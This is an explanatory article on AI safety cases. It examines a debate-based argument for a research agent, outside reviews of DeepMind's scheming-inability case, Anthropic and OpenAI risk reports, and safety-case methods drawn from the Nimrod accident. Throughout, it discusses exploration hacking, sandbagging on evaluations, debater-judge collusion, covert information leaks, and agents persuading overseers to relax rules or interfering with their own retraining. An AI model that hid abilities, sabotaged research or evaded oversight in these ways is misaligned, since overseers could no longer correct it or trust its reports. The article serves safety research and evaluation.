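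The sketch's main concern here is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids certain strategies so that training does not reinforce them. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model does. Suppose a debater could win by pointing out a certain kind of flaw but, to hide such flaws from developers, mentions them in only one debate in a million. In a training run of 100,000 debates, there is about a 10% chance that it mentions one at all. The reward curve levels off, just as it would if the debater had found the best strategy.

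The sketch therefore requires an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model is not giving up much reward by leaving strategies untried. This would also be evidence against collusion between the debaters, because a debater that doesn't point out its opponent's mistake gives up reward. Buhl and colleagues like this approach because developers would only have to compare the reward the model gets with the reward it could get, without defining or detecting "scheming". One idea is to freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. If her reward barely falls, she was probably not holding back. But Buhl and colleagues do not know how to get a robust guarantee, and call this a major gap.

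The reader who doubted the levelling-off also argued that a complete solution would be almost as hard as alignment itself. If the model knows a password that people can check but could never guess, a complete guarantee would have to ensure that the model reveals it, along with everything else it knows that people can check. The reader thought that handling some cases, up to some level of capability, was very doable. Buhl and colleagues assume that their agent is not extremely superhuman, which makes the task easier, but they would still have to say which hidden strategies the guarantee covers.

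### Models trained to hold back

The institute's agenda asked researchers to build models that hack exploration, so that others could test countermeasures. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform on chosen tasks. Some of these models kept scoring low on those tasks even when further training rewarded high scores, and still did well on other tasks.

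The countermeasures worked fairly well. A second model could usually distinguish these models from ones that really lacked the ability, and training on examples of good work quickly restored the hidden skill. However, the models were easy to catch because they reasoned openly about underperforming, and developers who need debate may have no examples of good work to train on. Jang and colleagues also found that current frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they have enough information about their training.

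Kenton and colleagues report a more reassuring result from their mathematics experiments. Training made the model more accurate, with or without debate, even when they had used a prompt to make it misaligned. This does not contradict Jang and colleagues, because a prompt is probably a weaker obstacle than a habit learned in training.

Brown, Kirch and colleagues tested exploration hacking within debate. In one experiment, they trained a critic that had learned to accept false answers about health but could catch other lies. Even a judge that never made a mistake was slow to undo this, and weaker judges were slower. In another, both debaters had instructions to give wrong answers on health questions, and longer debates slowed their recovery on that topic because what they learned on other topics had mostly stopped carrying over to health. They did not slow it by fooling the judge, which tended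 to penalise their attempts.

The finding comes from small models answering multiple-choice questions. If it holds for larger models, two parts of the safety case conflict. An extra round of debate helped a weak judge in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, which supports claim 2, but it could also make exploration hacking harder to train away, which would undermine claim 1.

### The debate that nobody could hold

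Claim 2 is awkward to support because developers need debate for questions whose answers they cannot check. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an imaginary computation, M, which would expand the whole tree of arguments and use a simulated human judge to evaluate the end of every path. With ten possible moves at each of ten turns, M would need ten billion verdicts, while a debate needs one.

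The claim then has two parts: debate gives almost the same answers as M, and M is almost always right, even if it contains small errors. Obfuscated arguments threaten the first part, because M would find a flaw that neither debater can locate. The proposed evidence is a proof about the protocol.

The second part requires that a tree of arguments can establish the truth. An experienced researcher's sense that a project will fail may be correct but hard to defend step by step. Buhl and colleagues worry more about false claims that are easy to defend. For example, one branch of an argument might show that a model is "robust" to typing errors, while another relies on its being "robust" to deliberate attacks. A judge who sees only the end of one branch cannot notice the change in meaning. Cross-examination can expose such inconsistencies, but prover-estimator debate does not include it.

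The judges also have to be accurate enough. Random mistakes should average out over training, so the sketch requires limits only on systematic error. The first limit is on how far people's judgements stray from the truth, and the second is on how far the simulated judge strays from people's judgements. Trial debates on questions with known answers could provide evidence for the first limit. The listed defeaters are that nobody knows how low the error has to be, that results from mathematics may not carry over to other subjects, and that people may have unnoticed biases. The second limit fails if the simulated judge deliberately misrepresents people's views, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. Buhl and colleagues propose testing whether the judge model is capable of such deception.

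They expected human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case, so they limited the agent to AI research without value judgements, where they thought people would be less biased. Three of them have since co-written a paper that makes this look optimistic. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that human judgement is systematically flawed on many tasks in alignment research, which the agent is also meant to do. One such task is deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a strong one. Another is combining many pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason, a problem for which they say existing debate protocols have no good solution.

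### Two empty boxes

Buhl and colleagues drew their argument as a diagram and left two of its evidence boxes empty. The first should hold evidence that exploration hacking is the main way for training to end up at the wrong equilibrium. They call this claim "mostly a hunch" and had no good evidence against another possibility, that training gets stuck. The second should hold evidence for stability, the claim that small errors in the probabilities given to subclaims do not change M's answers.

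In the diagram, a reviewer can see that nothing supports a claim such as "we expect exploration hacking to be the main obstacle", which is easy to read as settled in ordinary prose. An empty box also gives other researchers a specific problem to work on. For stability, the institute asks in its agenda for experiments on how small changes affect debate results, and for theorems that would turn unstable computations into stable ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since defined stability precisely, but a definition alone is not enough to fill the box.

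The empty boxes mark some of the gaps in the argument, but the largest gap may be in the box for exploration guarantees, which Buhl and colleagues filled in with a description of evidence that nobody has.

### A hundred errors, each the worst possible

A model that debates well in training may behave differently in use, because it meets new kinds of questions or because it was only pretending to share its developers' goals. To support claim 3, developers therefore keep training the model while it is in use. A debate evaluates every answer and action, and developers retrain the model after every k steps. They would have to show that they retrain often enough and update every copy. They may also need evidence that the model cannot turn off the training.

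The finished paper gets a stricter check. A version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper n times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper had a 30% chance of passing one debate, it would have a 0.24% chance of passing five independent debates. But the five debates share a model and a type of judge, so a paper that exploits a common blind spot could pass them all.

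All this works only in a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions cannot do much damage. The definition comes from Paul Christiano. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, and k the number of decisions before the next retraining. The setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. If training leaves an error rate of ε′, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, is at most roughly

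ρk√T + ρε′T.

The first term comes from errors the model makes while it is being corrected for changing conditions, and it grows more slowly than the number of decisions. The second comes from errors that training never removes, and it grows in proportion to the number of decisions. With k = 10 and ε′ = 1%, ignoring constant factors, the two terms are equal at a million decisions, and the second is larger after that.

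For a single run, the sketch uses a simpler count. A hypothetical agent that performs 10,000 actions with an error rate of 1% makes about 100 errors. Most random slips would probably do little harm, but as the institute's agenda points out, a sufficiently advanced model could choose where its failures fall. Buhl and colleagues therefore treat every error as the worst one possible, so the developer has to show that sabotage takes more than 100 bad actions. The argument holds comfortably if it takes 500, but if 20 well-chosen actions are enough, the error rate has to be below 0.2%.

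This count is weak because an error rate of 1% may be an average over many runs. An agent that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and badly throughout the hundredth has the same average, but makes 10,000 errors in that one run. Retraining might stop it partway, but only if the debates reveal the errors. The developer therefore needs an error limit that holds within each run. The developer also has to decide what counts as one action, which Buhl and colleagues list as an open question.

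Their own defeaters for claim 4 include these:

- continued training may make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions;
- the agent may spread its sabotage over many runs, using statements that are misleading but not false;
- separate runs may coordinate despite the resets, since the same model is behind all of them;
- the company may not follow its own procedure.

The safety case sketch develops its argument only for sabotage through research papers. Malicious code and escape from the datacentre would need separate arguments. In a high-stakes setting, where one error could be catastrophic, claims 3 and 4 fail.

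### Is the list complete?

Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is "not strong with current techniques". That is still true, and no single result would change it, because all four claims have to hold. The proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues supports parts of claims 1 and 2, but it doesn't establish whether training finds the equilibrium or whether the judges are good enough, and it doesn't address whether a company can tolerate 100 errors.

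The sketch's long list of assumptions omits or underplays a few things. It defines honesty as giving correct answers, but a correct answer can still do harm. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies this problem in doubly-efficient debate, where Alice writes out her whole argument. The judge accepts any probability close enough to the truth, so Alice can push each one slightly up or down without losing. When K = 1, the case in which the protocol needs the fewest resources, the margin is about 0.17 percentage points. The paper shows that these small shifts can carry information unrelated to the question, and that the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. It proposes checking for small errors that persist over several rounds.

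Buhl and colleagues use leaking information as their test case, but the wider concern is that an agent could steer people through its choice, order and framing of true statements. They list misleading truths among their defeaters, yet ε counts only wrong answers. The agent with 100 errors could also make any number of misleading true statements without changing the calculation.

The sketch also omits faulty training code. Claim 3 requires evidence that developers have set up the continued training correctly, but claim 1 doesn't require such evidence for the original training run. The accidents at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that it should.

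In the discussion of the online version, one author agreed that claim 4 was the weakest and said they had not emphasised enough that the set-up might not survive. The agent could persuade people to relax the rules, or interfere with its own retraining inside the datacentre. The author also said the sketch did little to address collusion between the debaters and the judge, but hoped that exploration guarantees could also help with this, and that a less capable judge model might be unable to collude.

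In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues, also at the institute, tested directly whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed cases. This is useful evidence from outside the debate argument, and Buhl and colleagues had suggested combining such evidence with evidence from debate. But it only covers how these models behaved in these tests, so it cannot fill the gaps in claims 1 and 2.

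The evidence on training, from Kenton and colleagues and from Guan and Hou, is mixed. Much of the theoretical work has moved to Resolution, which was originally called Sequent. Clark (2026) reported its launch in June in *Import AI 461*, and it has since announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Resolution plans to prove asymptotic guarantees under assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks themselves, and to use experiments to bring real training closer to those assumptions. One of its research topics is which equilibria training can reach, because debate is useless if training can't reach the safe ones.

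## A published safety case under outside review: Google DeepMind's argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case for a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas the debate sketch concerns an agent that no company has built. They argued that Gemini lacks the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reviews the argument as if a company were relying on it to deploy the model. Some of the weakest assumptions the review found concern people rather than the model.

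### An argument from inability

As the reviewers set it out, DeepMind's argument combines a claim about what severe harm requires with a claim about what Gemini 2.5 Pro can do:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled people and basic situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is knowledge of one's own circumstances, such as how people deploy and oversee the model, and the ability to use it.
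- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. The evidence is how it did on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

This kind of argument is attractive because it is meant to hold even if the model is misaligned, so nobody has to show that the model shares its developers' goals.

The argument also seems to have a margin for error, because the second claim is still true if engineers are wrong about only one of the two abilities. As with backup safeguards, this margin helps much less if the errors occur together, and a model that deliberately did badly on tests (sandbagging) could mislead engineers about both abilities at once. The margin doesn't help at all if a model can cause severe harm with only one of the abilities, or with neither.

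### Four person-months, mostly from public documents

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases that Robin Bloomfield, a co-author of the review, helped to develop. The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to look for reasons to believe it.

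Barrett and colleagues had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The published review does not include a reply from the company. Something the reviewers report as missing, such as a systematic record of hazards, may therefore exist inside DeepMind.

The reviewers needed a definition of "severe harm". DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide the threshold. The reviewers set their own at a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or injures thousands.

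### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

DeepMind's argument that a model would need the stealth of the most skilled people to cause severe harm depends on the claim that employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause such harm. Its diagram lists threat modelling and examples as the evidence for this claim, but Barrett and colleagues found neither in the paper. They found only a short paragraph saying that company oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled saboteurs. They call this an intuitive analogy and cite two incidents against it.

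On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite an estimate of at least $2 billion in losses in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single change got past the ordinary controls without any stealth.

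Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike is a counterexample by their definition. Both incidents were accidents, and DeepMind could reply that its argument is about deliberate harm, where a saboteur has to hide an intention that a careless engineer doesn't have. That would be a fair defence of the paper's text, which mostly discusses harm through scheming, but the claim in the diagram isn't limited to deliberate harm. And if a disastrous change can pass when nobody is hiding anything, someone who wanted a disaster might not need exceptional skill.

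The reviewers also mention the French bank Société Générale, which lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after one of its traders concealed unauthorized positions. This case is a closer match because the concealment was deliberate, although one can argue about how skilled it was.

DeepMind could make the weaker claim that ordinary oversight keeps severe harm by employees rare. This may well be true, but it would support only a statement about probability, and someone would have to estimate that probability.

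### Overseeing a model is not like overseeing staff

DeepMind acknowledged that even if oversight works on employees, it may not work as well on AI systems. Among the defeaters it listed are that a model may act faster than people can respond, have more opportunities to cause harm, and have narrow skills that its reviewers cannot follow. Companies may also oversee a model less strictly than staff because strict oversight is expensive.

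The volume of work alone greatly affects the chance that a harmful change gets past review. Suppose reviewers miss one harmful change in every 100. If an employee makes five harmful changes in a career, the chance that at least one gets through is about 5%. If a model makes 500, the chance is over 99%, even with equally careful reviewers. Barrett and colleagues add that many copies of one model can all make the same mistake, and that people stop checking carefully when they come to trust a system or get too many alerts. In one of DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time.

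DeepMind deserves credit for writing these doubts down, but it did not estimate how much risk they leave or explain why that risk is acceptable. In its argument, it still assumes that oversight of staff carries over to AI. Readers can check seL4's listed assumptions by testing whether the hardware behaves as seL4's model predicts, but they can't check "default oversight" in this way because the paper doesn't specify who reviews what, how quickly anyone can intervene, or who may switch the AI model off.

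### What the test results support

Barrett and colleagues weighed the tests by asking how much more likely the results would be if a claim were true than if it were false.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks top human-level stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
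| It does not reliably show the situationally aware behaviour that the tests measure | Moderate |
| It lacks the basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

The safety case depends on the broad claims, but support for them is weak because a model could fail the tests for other reasons, such as poor planning, clumsy tool use or sandbagging.

The eleven tests of situational awareness also provide less evidence than eleven independent tests would. Nine of them check essentially the same ability, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. The reviewers did not publish numerical weights, which they thought too subjective, but we can illustrate the effect with made-up ones. Suppose a model that lacks the ability is one and a half times as likely to fail each test as a model that has it. Starting from even odds, eleven independent failures would make us about 99%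 sure that the model lacks the ability, while three would make us only about 77% sure.

On stealth, the reviewers judged that two of the five tests gave meaningful support and that two others were weak evidence against DeepMind's claim.

### Deployed where, and as part of what?

DeepMind says its case applies to "internal deployment" but gives few details. The term could mean use by some staff at DeepMind, or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. A model could do very different amounts of harm in the two settings.

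The paper also does not specify what counts as the model. Barrett and colleagues drew up their own description of a deployed system, with eleven components including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers. They say DeepMind tested only one of these, the language model itself. In a real workplace, documents and stored notes could give the model knowledge it lacked during testing.

DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but set no measurable limit on how much they could improve. Developers are trying to make models better at planning and at understanding their situation, because customers want these abilities. The assumption that a model lacks them therefore becomes false when product development goes well, unlike most assumptions in a safety case, which become false when something goes wrong.

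### Three counter-cases

The reviewers then built three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that DeepMind's safety case does not justify its conclusion. The reviewers were not trying to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro will cause severe harm.

The first is that test results cannot establish that the model lacks the two abilities. A central concern is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests. DeepMind accepts that its results may underestimate the model, but gives no reason to rule this out. A model with some situational awareness could have the means and a motive to hide that awareness, so the tests are reliable only if the model lacks at least some of the ability they are meant to detect. The reviewers also argue that tests of behaviour alone could never give enough assurance for a decision this serious. Safety engineers typically want the probability of failure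 for such systems to be around one in a billion, and no known method of testing a system from the outside can demonstrate that.

The second counter-case consists of the objections to human oversight, plus one about circularity. If a company uses AI systems to help write the software that monitors AI systems, its oversight is no longer independent of the systems it oversees.

In the third, Barrett and colleagues argue that tests of a product are never enough without evidence about the organization behind it. They want to know, for example:

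- whether the tested version is the one that people use;
- whether anyone has checked the testing software;
- who can veto a deployment when there is commercial pressure;
- whether the staff responsible for safety are competent.

This last counter-case would apply to almost any published argument from an AI company, and the reviewers could not see what DeepMind does internally. The demand is still reasonable, because some failures are failures of process. Google accidentally penalized a later model's written reasoning during a training run, and even extensive testing of the finished model would not have been a good substitute for checking the training code.

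The counter-cases are easier to make than the safety case. In the counter-case about testing, the reviewers treat any single sufficiently strong objection as enough, while DeepMind's argument works only if every step holds. This is the right standard for a decision that could cause severe harm, but it means that readers can infer little about how unsafe the model is from the number of objections.

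### Was it ever meant to support a decision?

Barrett and colleagues call the tests thoughtful and commend DeepMind for publishing them. They also find the case more explicit about its structure, its reliance on tests and some of its own defeaters than most public justifications for deploying a frontier model. They think the gaps reflect the state of the field rather than a failing particular to DeepMind.

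The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide anything. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company's published summary of the model, cites the case, but the case may have been exploratory research. If so, some of the complaints are misplaced, because a research paper doesn't need a hazard log or a named official who can stop a launch. The objections to the claim about employees and to the inference from tests to deployment do not depend on the paper's purpose.

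### A fictional robot maker inherits the case

Manufacturers in other industries often build part of their own safety case on a supplier's. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried to do this with DeepMind's safety case. They invented a company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write its product code.

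DeepMind's safety case did not carry over to RobotCorp. This is not in itself a criticism, because DeepMind wrote the case for use inside Google. But RobotCorp would get the model without DeepMind's oversight, and the claim that a model needs exceptional stealth depends on that oversight. The reviewers therefore argue that what DeepMind presented as an inability case is really a control case, which relies on safeguards around the model. RobotCorp also tolerates much less harm. It considers any death unacceptable, as well as any loss of more than $10 million, which is a hundredth of the threshold the reviewers used for DeepMind.

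The team looked for "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are not literally true but are true enough for the purpose. They tested four candidates from the DeepMind case:

- stealth in AI systems is equivalent to stealth in people;
- oversight works as well on AI systems as on people;
- situational awareness consists of exactly three components;
- a model without both stealth and situational awareness cannot cause unacceptable harm.

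None of the four passed. The team withdrew the assumption about oversight because nobody had quantified it and no measurement could count for or against it. They replaced it with a claim about the share of deliberately planted harmful changes that RobotCorp's checks catch before the code enters a product. This claim is more useful because it can turn out to be false, but there is no evidence for it yet.

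The other three candidates lacked evidence and became defeaters. The team's full table has 18 defeaters, some inherited and some new. These are among them:

| What it challenges | Defeater | Team's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A model may act faster than people can respond | High |
| Test evidence | Both abilities are judged by the same kind of test | High |
| Test evidence | Tools and memory may add abilities that the tested model lacked | High |
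| Test evidence | The human scores used for comparison are noisy, and the comparison reverses on two of five tasks | Moderate |
| Definitions | "Basic situational awareness" has no precise meaning | Moderate |
| List of risks | Working with the agent may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways | High |
| Risk target | The figure of 1 in 10,000 has no derivation | Moderate |

The risk target is RobotCorp's, not DeepMind's. RobotCorp's safety case claims that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. "Moderate" seems too mild a rating for the missing derivation of this number, because other numbers depend on it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues split the 1 in 10,000 equally between harm with and without human malice, then split the share without malice equally between scheming and mistakes, which gives scheming 1 in 40,000. Their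 draft then allots all of that to harm through product code, leaving nothing for scheming that does harm in other ways.

How well the code checks must perform is supposed to follow from these shares. Suppose the agent is certain to make one harmful change, and the robot's physical safeguards fail to prevent the harm one time in 100. To stay within 1 in 40,000, the checks must catch at least 99.75% of such changes. To be 95% confident that they do, testers would need to plant about 1,200 harmful changes and see the checks catch every one. If the overall target should have been one in a million, they would need to plant about 120,000, and without a derivation of the target, RobotCorp cannot know which test to run.

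By the end of the exercise, the team had narrowed RobotCorp's decision to whether to pay for more work on safeguards and evidence, leaving deployment for later. This shows that having to act on an assumption, instead of commenting on it, can lead people to change the decision they are making. The exercise does not independently confirm the April review, because it used invented roles and a draft argument, and Stephen Barrett and Robin Bloomfield worked on both papers.

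### Safety cases at OpenAI and risk reports at Anthropic

OpenAI has since begun to adopt safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

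OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, separates research, use by staff and public release, and requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. This is more specific than a single undefined "internal deployment". Some of its assumptions are also testable. For instance, a central system should be able to stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An auditor can give such an order and time the result. The 35 seconds do not include the time someone needs to notice a problem and decide to give the order, which may be much longer.

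OpenAI has covered internal use more narrowly elsewhere. In May, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applied its assessment of the most serious risks to released models, and to internal models only "in some cases", for risks from getting around oversight.

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which do much the same job as safety cases. It described the first, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for possible future obligations under its own safety policy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the unredacted text. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and that this conclusion would also hold for future models within a specified scope. METR agreed with the assessment. Readers can use such a scope to see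 when the argument stops applying. DeepMind's safety case defined its scope only loosely, as "immediate successors" for four months.

METR has been more critical of some later reports. It reviewed a February 2026 version of Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and a revised version from March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly but that more analysis would help in places. A separate Anthropic report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR was judging the argument, so the risk could still be very low.

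METR could ask for material that Anthropic had not published, whereas DeepMind's reviewers had to invent their own description of the system. A reviewer who has only public documents can often tell whether a company has stated an assumption, but not whether the assumption is true. Outside review of this kind is still optional. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an external review of the company's August 2026 report and had not done so.

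OpenAI is trying a closer arrangement. In November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would work on its premises to examine its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The protocols cover conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Assessors who can talk to the staff overseeing a model are much better placed to find out what "default oversight" means in practice.

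## How to write assumptions into a safety case and test them

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Three organizations had worked on its safety case, one of them as an independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people involved had already assumed the aircraft was safe, and that this assumption had undermined the whole exercise.

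### A safety case for an aircraft that was "safe anyway"

The most likely cause of the fire was fuel that overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a hot-air duct. The manufacturer had fitted the duct in about 1969 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, so the danger was years old when work on the safety case began in 2001. BAE Systems did the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence team did the third, and the company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This turned the work into a paperwork exercise:

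- BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard from the duct, and gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job.
- The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and later rated the fire hazard "tolerable".
- QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.
- A duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, and nobody treated it as the warning it was.

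The aircrew and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed, Haddon-Cave recalled in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017).

The fatal hazard was on the list as number H73, but nobody had to produce evidence about it before the aircraft flew again. A safety case should therefore both state each assumption and require someone to produce evidence about it.

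Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", to remind people that they are about managing risk, not assuming safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Defence rejected the proposal. The British military's manual, the MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, still describes the safety case regime as good practice.

### Where a diagram puts the assumptions

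Many safety engineers draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). In the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a rectangle holds a claim, a circle refers to evidence, and arrows show which elements support which. Three other elements state the argument's conditions. The examples below come from the safety case for a research agent trained through debate.

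| Element | Purpose | Where it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Defines or limits what a claim is about | The claim and everything below it | The agent works offline for 12 hours |
| Assumption | States something that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | The claim or step and everything below it | Judges' systematic error is small |
| Justification | Explains why the author chose a claim or a step | Only the element it is attached to | People cannot check the whole paper themselves |

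Reviewers can use the rule about where an assumption applies to see how much of the argument depends on it. The entire argument depends on an assumption attached to the top claim, but only the argument below a given step depends on an assumption attached to that step.

But GSN does not let an author attach supporting evidence to an assumption. This makes a GSN assumption a poor way to record an idealizing assumption, where the doubt matters most, though it is fine for "the laws of physics will not change next year". Tim Kelly, who developed much of the method, told students in *Safety Cases* (2011) that assumptions need to be both explicit and argued for. An author can argue for an assumption by writing it as an ordinary claim. If the evidence doesn't exist yet, a hollow diamond marks the claim as undeveloped.

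The other common notation is claims-arguments-evidence. Each step of the argument can have a side-warrant, which states why the subclaims are enough to establish the claim above them. Bloomfield and Rushby's "sideclaims" serve the same purpose. For example, a developer might argue that an agent is rarely wrong because debate gives the right answer whenever the judges are right, and the judges are rarely wrong. The side-warrant might be that the agent behaves in use as it did in training. Otherwise, the agent could often be wrong in use even if both subclaims were true.

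Side-warrants are easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticize a published framework for resting the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack directly on evidence, with no side-warrant to explain why that evidence is enough.

A diagram can also make an argument look better than it is. Haddon-Cave has seen GSN charts that were yards long and warns of "a false comfort in complexity".

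### Recording reasons for doubt

Once an assumption is written down, people can look for defeaters. The argument that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years had one of each of the three types in the Tweety example.

- Rebutting (against the claim): fuel could reach a duct at 400 degrees.
- Undermining (against the evidence): the record was less clean than people thought, because the fleet had a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s.
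- Undercutting (against the step from one to the other): the record came mostly from a younger aircraft that flew less often, and for about 20 of those years it had no permanent refuelling equipment.

With an idealizing assumption, the undercutting kind is usually the one to look for first.

Eliminative argumentation, the method of Goodenough and colleagues, builds confidence in a claim by removing doubts about it one at a time. They write 8|10 when eight of a claim's ten known doubts have been removed. On that scale the Nimrod's hazards would have scored 6|10 or worse, which would have been harder to sign off than a thick report. The score is not a probability, because it doesn't reflect how serious the remaining doubts are or include any that nobody has thought of.

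Assurance 2.0, which the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case used, makes the search for defeaters part of writing the case. The developer has to refute each defeater, change the argument, or accept what is left as a residual doubt and explain why it is tolerable. Bloomfield and Rushby aim to reach a point where no credible new doubt would change the decision.

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, says the search should take place every time the author splits a claim into smaller ones, and that authors should challenge their own work before any independent reviewer sees it. His example is an insulin pump. The first version of the case covers three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. The developers then raise five challenges and answer each one differently.

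- The pump as manufactured may differ from the design document. They add evidence about how engineers wrote and reviewed the document.
- Users may modify the pump. They reject this challenge, because tests before release show that the pump is tamper-proof.
- People may not follow the user's guide. The operator has to provide training and independent audits, and some of these records will not exist until the pumps are in use.
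- The list of hazards may be incomplete. They examine how they compiled it, and also set up a way for users to report new hazards.
- Earlier pumps caused allergic reactions, which the list omits. They add the hazard and a new claim about it.

The worry about the design document is that it assumes the pumps are built as designed, and the answer to this worry is rather weak. Careful authors and reviewers make the document more likely to be correct, but the developers could also compare some finished pumps with the design.

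### Defeater Cards

People who find a defeater often record it badly. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and noticed that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work". They propose a standard card with an identifier, version, date and status, followed by six groups of fields:

- what the defeater challenges, and where it came from;
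- why it matters, including the assumptions behind it and how severe it is;
- who assessed it, and with what expertise;
- when it arises, how often, and at what stage of the system's life;
- where it applies, both in the system and in its surroundings;
- how the developers respond, how reliable the response is, and what risk remains.

One of their cards concerns a drone that flies out of its operator's sight. The safety case includes the claim that the drone reliably detects all nearby aircraft, on the assumption that combining radar, radio signals and a camera provides redundancy. In glare or partial cloud the sensors can give conflicting readings, and if they are badly calibrated, combining them amplifies the errors. According to the card, this happened in 15 of 100 test missions. The proposed fix keeps the camera from pointing too near the sun, but it isn't available on every aircraft,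 so the defeater's status is "open".

A reviewer learns much more from this than from "the sensors may fail". But the card lacks two things that the Nimrod case needed, a field for a person who must act and an expiry date. To protect privacy, it gives contributors' professional backgrounds instead of their names. It does have a date of discovery and room for events that should trigger another look.

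Recording each assumption separately, even if done well, can also miss what the assumptions have in common. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI listed the assumptions behind their plan for aligning very capable models, and warned that different alignment plans may rest on correlated assumptions. For example, a developer who falls back from debate to human feedback still relies on human judges. The entry for each assumption should therefore list everything that depends on that assumption.

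### A full entry: human judges' systematic error is bounded

The entry below is for the research agent trained through debate. The numbers are illustrative, but each has a derivation, because a threshold without one would itself be a defeater. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and needs at least 500 wrong ones to sabotage the research, so its error rate must stay below 5%. The developer keeps half of that as a safety margin, allots 1 percentage point to misjudged debates, and leaves 1.5 points for other sources of error, such as imperfect training.

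| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | When trained debaters argue, most qualified judges would pick the wrong side in at most 1% of debates |
| Claim it supports | The agent is wrong in at most 2.5% of cases |
| Also depends on it | The final check of each paper, and any fallback that uses the same judges |
| Evidence required | 628 debates on questions with known answers, 15 judges for each, and no more than two wrong majorities |
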